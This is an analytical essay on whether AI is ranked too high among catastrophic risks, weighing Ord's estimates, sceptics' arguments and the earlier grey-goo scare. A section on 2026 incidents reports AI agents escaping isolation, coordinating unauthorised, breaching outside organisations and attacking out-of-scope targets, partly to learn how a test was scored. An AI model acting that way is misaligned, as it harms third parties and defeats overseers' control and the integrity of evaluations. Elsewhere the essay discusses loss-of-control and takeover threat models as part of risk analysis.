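# Arguments that AI is ranked too high among catastrophic risks, against nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

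## What it means to rank AI first among catastrophic risks

Researchers who study catastrophic risk compare hazards that could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, usually including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. In the best-known comparison, AI ranks first, far above nuclear war and climate change. Specialists in those other hazards object to that order, and so do people who doubt that AI poses much of a catastrophic risk at all. Readers need to know what a ranking measures before they can judge the objection. It might order hazards by probability, by expected harm, or by how much they deserve further work, and a hazard can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

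### The terms

Extinction is a demanding standard because it means the death of every human being. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the possible causes, the Cambridge researcher ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Suppose AI systems took over every position of power and kept several billion people alive and comfortable, but those people could never regain control. This would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived, because the loss would be permanent.

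A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not civilisation recovers. A nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests and starved 2 billion people would be a global catastrophe on any definition, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt, even over centuries. Writers disagree about the threshold. A common one is 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a lower one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it counts as a global catastrophe only under the lower threshold.

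Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm. A hazard with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 million people has an expected toll of 10 million deaths. A hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8 million. The two are close on this measure, but only the second threatens extinction, and anyone who also counts the people who would otherwise have lived later will think it much worse.

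### Ord's table

The ranking at the centre of the dispute comes from *The Precipice*, a book that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020. Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each hazard would bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. These are the main entries:

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
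| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made hazards | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made hazards | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, a failure researchers call misalignment. An engineered pandemic starts with a pathogen that people altered or designed.

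On Ord's figures, AI is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe, and a hundred times as likely as nuclear war. Ord warned that each figure could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3. An error that large could eliminate AI's lead over engineered pandemics, since a third of AI's 1 in 10 is 1 in 30, the figure for engineered pandemics. AI would still rank above nuclear war and climate change. Even with AI at 1 in 30 and nuclear war at 3 in 1,000, AI leads by a factor of about eleven. A critic who ranks nuclear war first therefore has to reject Ord's reasoning or his measure.

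These probabilities are one careful person's judgements, not measurements, and they already allow for the efforts that Ord expects humanity to make against each hazard. He thought the total would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual. ÓhÉigeartaigh says it is reasonable to see "some element of guesswork" in the estimates, and that better numbers are hard to get because some of the hazards are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some would do their worst only in combination. For AI, the lack of precedent is the main difficulty. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) listed what Ord could not know, including what form a powerful system would take, when it would arrive, how fast it would advance and how far its values might differ from ours. It reported that he was aware of all these unknowns when he reached his high figure. A sceptic can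 fairly reply that such ignorance justifies a wide range of estimates but does not by itself justify a high one.

ÓhÉigeartaigh compares Ord's total with a 2008 survey in which experts on global catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%, mostly from new or future technologies. The survey offers only limited support for Ord's total, because its answers were also subjective and it came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Ord later wrote his book.

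### How Ord changed his view

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed the four best-known hazards. He gave no new numbers, saying that the old ones were round figures and that "none of them have moved that far", but he did say which direction each risk had moved.

Climate risk was down, for two reasons. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, the basis for many of the direst predictions. And the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, had narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The panel's earlier estimate had left about a 1 in 6 chance of values above the old range, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility. Ord pointed out that people changed the emissions path by acting, whereas the climate's sensitivity was never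 as high as they had feared it might be.

Nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to lapse in February 2026 with little prospect of a successor. Ord thought stockpiles would most likely grow as a result. That matters for his original estimate, which he kept low partly because scientists knew of no way that an all-out war with the arsenals of the time could kill everyone.

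Ord found the picture on pandemics mixed. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next outbreak. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord also worried that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would teach more people how to make dangerous pathogens.

The picture for AI was also mixed. When Ord wrote his book, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to win against any opponent, and they learned nothing about human values. Language models learn a great deal about what people care about from the vast body of human writing they are trained on. Ord said the difficulty is now making them care about it too, rather than giving them the information. Language models were also not agents by default, although he expected that people would turn them into agents.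 He feared that the race between the largest technology companies would push laboratories into riskier releases, but he saw it as good news that governments had begun to take the danger seriously.

These shifts are all far too small to close a hundredfold gap. Someone who accepts Ord's starting figures and all of his revisions still ranks AI far above nuclear war.

### The 2023 statement

Many people know the comparison from a one-sentence statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in May 2023. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technique behind modern AI, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind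 and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Because the statement puts AI "alongside" the other risks, a signatory could think nuclear war is the greater danger and still agree with all of it. Even in its own headline, the Center claimed only that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement is therefore not evidence that experts rank AI first, and someone can object to that ranking without objecting to the statement.

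### Why defenders put AI first

One reason to rank AI first is that a capable AI system that treated people as an obstacle could go on acting against the survivors of a disaster, whereas a virus does not search for people on remote islands and the cold after a nuclear war would lift after some years. This is why ÓhÉigeartaigh, who thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, describes loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop an AI system) as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. The damage might also be permanent even if few people died, since people who had lost control to a stronger system might be unable to take it back. The danger may also come soon. *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that investors are paying to make AI ever more capable, while nobody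 is putting tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses. Ord is less sure about the timing. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work, could easily be more than a decade away. He thought a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly build better ones was unlikely, though still credible.

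### Four meanings of "ranked too high"

People who say AI is ranked too high among catastrophic risks can mean different things, and a good reply to one of these claims may not address another.

Some mean that the probability is inflated. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that neither unaligned AI nor engineered pandemics pose nearly as high a risk as Ord believes, though if both figures fall together, AI may still rank above pathogens. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compares the two directly. Asked to choose between an AI escaping the lab and killing millions and a virus doing the same, he told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), "The worry is the virus." His claim is about the likelihood of millions of deaths, whereas Ord's table concerns something thousands of times larger, so both could be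 right.

A critic can also object that the ranking counts the wrong harm, without disputing any of the probabilities. Ord's measure counts a nuclear war that kills half of humanity only to the extent that the survivors might never recover. That will seem a strange way to compare hazards to someone who cares mainly about people now alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a related criticism, that a focus on extinction and hypothetical future lives draws attention away from catastrophes already under way, particularly among marginalised and indigenous peoples. This disagreement is about values, so more evidence about AI would not settle it.

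The ranking also depends on which cause a catastrophe is counted under. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a pathogen that kills billions. Ord discussed this danger under pandemics in his 2024 talk. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), the Lancet Commission on global threats to health put the design of bioweapons under malicious use of AI. The choice changes whether the pandemic risk or the AI risk looks larger, even though the event and its probability stay the same. The same problem arises when an AI system acts by itself. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, described in Scientific American how his team tested whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, biological pathogens or climate change. It is not obvious how much of AI's share of the risk would remain if every disaster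 that works through an older hazard were excluded.

Lastly, a critic may accept the size of the AI risk and deny that the next dollar or researcher should go to it. A smaller risk may be easier to reduce, so extra effort might do more good there. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) comes close to this position. It says that developers must eventually face the existential risk from AI, but that with limited resources policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. By this it means other AI harms, not nuclear weapons or disease, and it relied on a July 2025 view that dangerous capabilities were still remote. But the same kind of argument could equally favour work on pathogens, and it does not depend on dangerous AI being far off.

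The example below uses invented figures to show how much these claims can differ. In it, a "partial disaster" kills 2 billion people and is followed by recovery, while extinction kills 8 billion.

| Hazard | Chance of extinction | Chance of a partial disaster | Expected deaths | Share of extinction risk that the next $1 billion removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 1% | 260 million | 0.1% |
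| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 10% | 280 million | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 20% | 408 million | 1% |

AI ranks first by chance of extinction, with an estimate of 3%. Someone who thinks this is inflated and puts it at 0.3% would rank engineered pandemics first. Someone who accepts the 3% but ranks by expected deaths would put nuclear war first and AI last. The order also depends on how the risks are classified. If half of AI's 3% consists of cases in which an AI system spreads an engineered pathogen, counting those cases as pandemics instead gives pandemics 2.5% and AI 1.5%. Pandemics then rank first, although the total risk to humanity is unchanged.

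In the table's last column, the next billion dollars reduces the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points if spent on AI and by 0.01 points if spent on pandemics. A donor could therefore agree that AI is the largest extinction risk in the table and still fund work on pathogens. Conversely, a donor who thinks AI's probability is badly inflated could have good reason to fund AI safety first. If the true figure were 0.3%, but the next billion dollars could remove a tenth of it, that money would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.03 points.

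## The objection that nuclear and biological threats are demonstrated and AI catastrophe is hypothetical

Atomic bombs destroyed two Japanese cities in 1945, and the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. No AI system has done anything comparable, and many critics take this as a reason to move AI down the ranking. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nuclear weapons and pandemics have killed people on a large scale.
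2. AI has not.
3. Hazards that have already done great harm should rank above hazards that have not.

If all three hold, AI belongs below nuclear war and pandemics, however alarming the scenarios about it are. Few people dispute the facts about the past, so the argument depends mostly on whether past harm should determine the ranking.

### Who makes the argument

Critics usually make this case in interviews and letters. The philosophers Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) note that scepticism about existential risk from AI has had extensive media coverage but little rigorous study. Most critics also leave the premise about ranking unstated, though the blogger stevinson (2024) comes close to stating it in *Is AI an Existential Risk?*. He thinks climate change and nuclear war qualify as existential risks because they have "a proven threat model and clear evidence", whereas the case that AI qualifies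 depends on speculation about future technology.

Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz that he worries more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping from one, and called the choice "no contest". He said of the dangers people foresee from future AI systems, "We are very far away." His ranking therefore depends partly on timing, and he could put AI first without contradicting himself if such systems arrived.

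A week after the 2023 extinction statement, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that it brings other risks, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated power. His objection was that he saw no mechanism for extinction, and he said he would talk to people who might be able to describe one. He did not compare AI with nuclear weapons or disease. Some of those who fear AI most admit that a mechanism is hard to describe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

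At the Munk debate in Toronto in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. In an interview that Rudyard Griffiths recorded beforehand, she said that AI systems have no desires or agency of their own. The only scenario she found plausible was malicious people using AI, and she doubted that it would give them a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity. She also said that institutions and technologies form layers that protect society from sudden shocks. But those layers also offer some protection against pandemics and war, so her point is a reason to lower every risk in Ord's table, not to rank AI lower.

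Karl von Wendt, who disagreed with Mitchell and admitted his bias, summarised the debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). By his account, Mitchell dismissed the fears as ungrounded speculation, and her debate partner Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AI was about as likely as an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to their side. Almost two-thirds of the voters still supported the motion, and the swing may be noise, because the voting system failed on the night and people voted later by email.

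Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* lists mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse of AI among the neglected problems. Like the Brookings argument, this argument would only move effort from one danger of AI to another. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes*, replied that by this logic climate change distracts from obesity, and everything distracts from everything else.

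### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

A defender of AI's high ranking might say that people can estimate the probability of a catastrophe before one happens. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has found a sound way to do this for AI. They say a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can only count past cases, reason from a model or ask the sceptic to trust their judgement.

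Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

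Scientists can use a model to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help scientists calculate how big an impact must be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The model works because an impact is a purely physical event. Some researchers have tried to model AI by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such an estimate is shaky and does not cover loss of control.

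Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, modelled the danger as a series of conditional probabilities and put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He warned that averages can mislead when the inputs are very uncertain. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 90% or 1%, the average risk is about 9%. Yet in seven of the eight combinations, at least one step has the low value and the risk is below 1%. The average is high only because of the one combination in which every step is likely. A model like this also needs a probability for every step, and if nobody has observed a step, its probability has to come from judgement.

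Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median among superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the upper end of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower end of the superforecasters', even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

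Past accuracy can't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ for only about one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the average gap between their scores is about 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1. Since the effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, it takes around 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million, forecasts to tell the two apart. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

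This shows only that forecasters could routinely exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict AI development. That principle is reasonable for making policy, but it does not help with a ranking, where underestimating a risk is as much a mistake as overestimating it.

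If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can confidently rank it below nuclear war. LeCun's comparison with asteroids has the same weakness as a 10% forecast of AI catastrophe, because he applies a well-founded estimate for asteroids to AI without a comparable model.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to show how little evidence may support a probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls "Belief", is 1/6. The evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. "Plausibility" is everything the evidence against does not rule out, here 4/6. Ignoring the unseen sides gives the ordinary estimate of 1/3. The table compares the die with two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%.

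| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert who claims full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert who admits knowing little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The second expert has almost no evidence for or against a catastrophe. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance of this kind. A critic could therefore be right that the evidence for a nuclear catastrophe is much stronger, even if a defender is right that an AI catastrophe is more probable. Neither of Lohn's measures settles the ranking, because someone who looked only at Belief would ignore every new danger until evidence arrived, while using only Plausibility would lead them to worry about anything that nobody had ruled out.

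### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics under the same test

Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk from asteroids, but they do not examine nuclear war or pandemics in the same way. Risk estimates for those two threats would be better supported than estimates for AI, though not as well supported as those for asteroids.

Past cases are of little help in estimating the risk of nuclear war. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no two countries have exchanged nuclear strikes in the 77 years since. When an event has not happened in a number of similar, independent years, a rule of thumb puts the highest yearly chance consistent with that record at 3 divided by the number of years, which here is about 4%. The record is also consistent with a yearly chance of 0.01%. Over a century, a yearly chance of 4% makes a nuclear exchange almost certain, while 0.01% makes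 it about 1% likely. There is also no past case of a nuclear war that caused extinction.

Models help more, because physicists can calculate the effects of blast and fire, and climate scientists can estimate how much smoke would cool the planet, although their estimates differ. No physical model predicts whether a leader will order an attack. Being able to model the effects is still a real advantage over AI, where researchers have to guess both whether control will fail and what would happen next. But better knowledge does not always raise a risk's ranking, and it is part of the reason Ord's figure for nuclear war is low.

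Natural diseases have caused many pandemics, but no known pandemic began with a pathogen engineered as a weapon. Epidemiologists can model how a disease with given properties would spread, but they cannot calculate whether someone will create and release it. Broad and Metz cite 1 in 30 as Ord's estimate for a pandemic, but that is his figure for engineered pandemics. His figure for natural ones is 1 in 10,000. Almost all the existential risk he assigns to pandemics therefore comes from engineered ones, which have no known precedent.

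Extrapolating from past deaths is unreliable even when the records are good. The pseudonymous blogger titotal makes this point about terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, then turns to AI. So few people have died because of AI that extrapolating from those deaths would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but those deaths involve current AI, and the worry is about systems that do not yet exist.

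### Whether past harm should decide the order

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people, far fewer than the 10 million deaths that mark the lower of the two thresholds for a global catastrophe. By that measure, nuclear war is also undemonstrated. The 1918 influenza passes only the lower threshold, and it came nowhere near causing extinction. Past harm therefore best supports Etzioni, because he asked about millions of deaths, and viruses have killed millions many times.

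A critic can answer that nuclear war is less speculative than an AI takeover. Nuclear bombs work, thousands of them exist, and governments have plans for using them. Getting from Hiroshima to a global catastrophe mainly requires imagining more explosions and estimating the effect of their smoke, while getting from a chatbot to the end of humanity requires imagining a system with abilities that no system has yet shown. It seems to me that this difference should count, even though neither catastrophe has happened.

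The objection does not justify a rule that demonstrated hazards always come first. Anyone following that rule could not rank a new hazard until its first disaster, and would have dismissed the atomic bomb until 1945. The rule would also put engineered pandemics near the bottom, which few of these critics want. It fails completely for extinction, because nobody would be left to revise the ranking afterward.

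Byrnes adds that a threat can be real without being close. If astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, he says, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. A commenter on his post replied that several space agencies would independently check the meteor's path and publish their calculations, and that nothing similar exists for AI. The reply is fair, because the meteor example supports ranking a distant, hypothetical danger highly only when there is good evidence that it is coming.

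Some filter is necessary, since otherwise the ranking would have to include every danger anyone can imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor mention alien invasion, which governments sensibly ignore. Grey goo is another example, though people once took it more seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against relying on the size of the harm alone. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate of the probability of catastrophe could seem to justify halting AI development, so they ask what the estimate is based on.

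A more moderate rule would lower a hazard's estimated probability according to how many of the necessary steps nobody has observed. Whether this changes the ranking depends on how large the reduction is. On Ord's figures, the estimate for AI would have to fall more than a hundredfold for AI to rank below nuclear war. It would have to fall only a little more than threefold for AI to rank below engineered pandemics, but the rule would also lower the estimate for pandemics, because they depend on unobserved steps too.

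### What the incidents of 2026 add

Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about some of those steps. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

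Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute found related behaviour in simulations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off.

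The argument that AI could end humanity through loss of control depends on several assumptions. AI systems must be able to carry out complicated projects without help, and some must do things that nobody authorised. People must then fail to stop them in time. The systems must also be strong enough to overcome everyone who resists, and must use that strength in a way that kills people or permanently takes away their power.

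The incidents are good evidence for unauthorised action. In 2023 Mitchell pointed out that a famous story about GPT-4 hiring a worker to solve an online puzzle was misleading, because a person had prompted the model and typed everything in. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, organised much of their attack themselves. They also broke into another company's systems to understand a test. This resembles a danger Yoshua Bengio described to Griffiths before the debate, that controlling its surroundings may be useful to a system pursuing almost any goal. Anthropic's breaches are weaker evidence of this, because the faulty test set-up was a human mistake.

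The incidents also show that people can be slow to notice a failure. LeCun told Griffiths that developers would keep early systems in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and could turn them off. The isolation failed in the Hugging Face incident. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely culprits until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then moved to contain them, so the incident is evidence of a delayed response, not of a permanent loss of control.

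None of this shows that an AI system could defeat a determined human response, let alone kill everyone. Business Today notes that the incidents have intensified concern even though current systems remain far from the abilities that extinction would require. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a much smaller disaster in September, when he said AI agents might soon take over much of the internet. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, he spoke of billions of dollars in damage, and some experts consider the idea far-fetched. RAND's researchers concluded in 2025 that safeguards prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present".

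How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person doubted. Someone who thought AI systems would never act outside their instructions has good reason to reconsider. Someone who accepted that they might, but expected people to regain control, has seen people do so. People can also read too much into each new event. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that many people interpret everything in light of a story they have been telling for more than a decade. The best protection is to ask which step an incident supports, and whether it would have counted as evidence for the other side if it had turned out differently.

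### Fear of new risks

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, offers a psychological explanation for the alarm about AI. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz. People think flying is more dangerous than driving, although it is safer. AI is poorly understood and seems to be outside our control, so it causes great concern.

Hammitt's remark might suggest that people rank AI too high, but it also suggests that they have become too comfortable with nuclear weapons and disease. If so, the right correction might be to worry more about those hazards and no less about AI. The remark also describes the general public, whereas people who build AI every day are used to it and, by the same reasoning, might tolerate its dangers too easily.

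The comparison with flying works because we can tell from accident statistics which fear is mistaken. We have no such statistics for AI catastrophe. Stevinson notes that passengers in 1930 were about 200 times as likely to be killed as passengers forty years later. He uses the figure to show that engineers make new technologies safer, and LeCun makes the same argument about jet engines. But the figure also shows that people in 1930 had good reason to be afraid of flying.

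Ng cites a collection of past panics about new technologies, including elevators and cars, as a warning against the fear of AI. The collection cannot show how often such alarms are false, because it leaves out the warnings that proved correct. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and engineers could fix the cause. The same process may work for AI accidents like those of 2026, but not for one that left nobody to investigate it.

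## Grey goo, a feared risk that fell off the list

Twenty-five years ago, some people who studied human extinction thought nanotechnology was a greater danger than AI. The public's attention was caught by "grey goo", a scenario in which microscopic machines copy themselves out of whatever they touch until they have consumed every living thing. Hardly anyone now puts it near the top of a list of catastrophic risks. A sceptic can ask why AI should be ranked any higher, since the case for grey goo also came from a few clever people reasoning about a machine nobody had built.

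### Drexler's assemblers

The fear began with the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines he called assemblers. An assembler would hold reactive molecules in precise positions so that they bonded where its designer wanted. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Drexler expected such machines to bring manufacturing without pollution, near-immortality and the settlement of the solar system.

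A machine that can build almost anything can also build a copy of itself. Repeated doubling would make assemblers cheap, but also dangerous if nobody could stop it. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

Rough arithmetic shows how the time could be so short. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and all the living matter on Earth, without its water, weighs around a trillion tonnes, which is 10³⁰ times as much, or about 100 doublings. At one doubling an hour, the descendants of a single machine of bacterial weight would outweigh all life in a little over four days. Real machines would probably run short of energy or materials well before then, so the calculation explains why people found replication frightening but doesn't show that it could go that far.

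### How nanotechnology reached the top of the list

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that he had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists then convinced him that the machines might not work, or not soon. In the summer of 1999, another physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy changed his mind and wrote that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". The news was weak evidence for this forecast, since a molecule that works as a switch does not build anything.

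Joy worried about nanotechnology, engineered organisms and intelligent robots for the same reason. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, whereas one self-copying machine can become many. He thought grey goo could start with a simple laboratory accident.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ways in which intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. He ranked accidental grey goo sixth, below deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, which came first. Nuclear war was second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in was third, badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and an engineered pathogen was fifth. Bostrom said he meant the order as a basis for discussion more than as a firm claim.

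Bostrom ranked an accident below a deliberate attack because engineers could take precautions against it. They could avoid self-replication altogether, or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. An attacker would omit these precautions. Bostrom also thought that a destructive machine would be much easier to develop than a defence against it, and that its makers would not need the rare isotopes or large factories that make nuclear programmes easier to detect.

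### The 2008 survey

Six years later, nanotechnology still shared first place. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal questionnaire that they had circulated at a conference in Oxford that July. This is the survey behind the 19% estimate of extinction before 2100 that ÓhÉigeartaigh set beside Ord's total. Participants gave their best guess of the chance of various disasters before 2100, and these were some of the median answers:

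| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Nanotechnology weapons seemed as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely to cause either of the two lesser disasters. A nanotechnology accident, which is what most people mean by grey goo, seemed only a tenth as likely as the weapons to cause extinction.

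Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered or what they specialised in, but the programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) gives some idea of who attended. Its early speakers included Jonathan Wiener, who studies how governments regulate risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, already known for his warnings about AI. Few people at such a meeting could have known the chemistry of assemblers well. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the true medians were lower. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

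By 2020, nanotechnology had no line of its own among the main entries in Ord's table, while AI had risen to 1 in 10.

### Why the fear faded

The best-known scientific argument against assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom taking part in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they handled would stick to them.

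Drexler answered in an open letter, which Baum's magazine, *Chemical & Engineering News*, published in December 2003 along with three further letters. He said that assemblers needed no fingers because they would bring whole molecules together without gripping each atom, like enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but replied that the known ones work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. He argued that a water-based assembler would have many of the weaknesses of a living thing, while a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

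Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes. Small conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by controlling every contact between them. Smalley thought this was fantasy. He wrote that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually in the wrong way, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

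By then they disagreed only about how long that list is, and neither had an experiment to settle it. Drexler relied on the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and Smalley on what chemists know about how hard reactions are to control. Smalley also took Drexler's failure to offer a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work. That does not follow, because people often fail to explain how to build something that later turns out to be possible.

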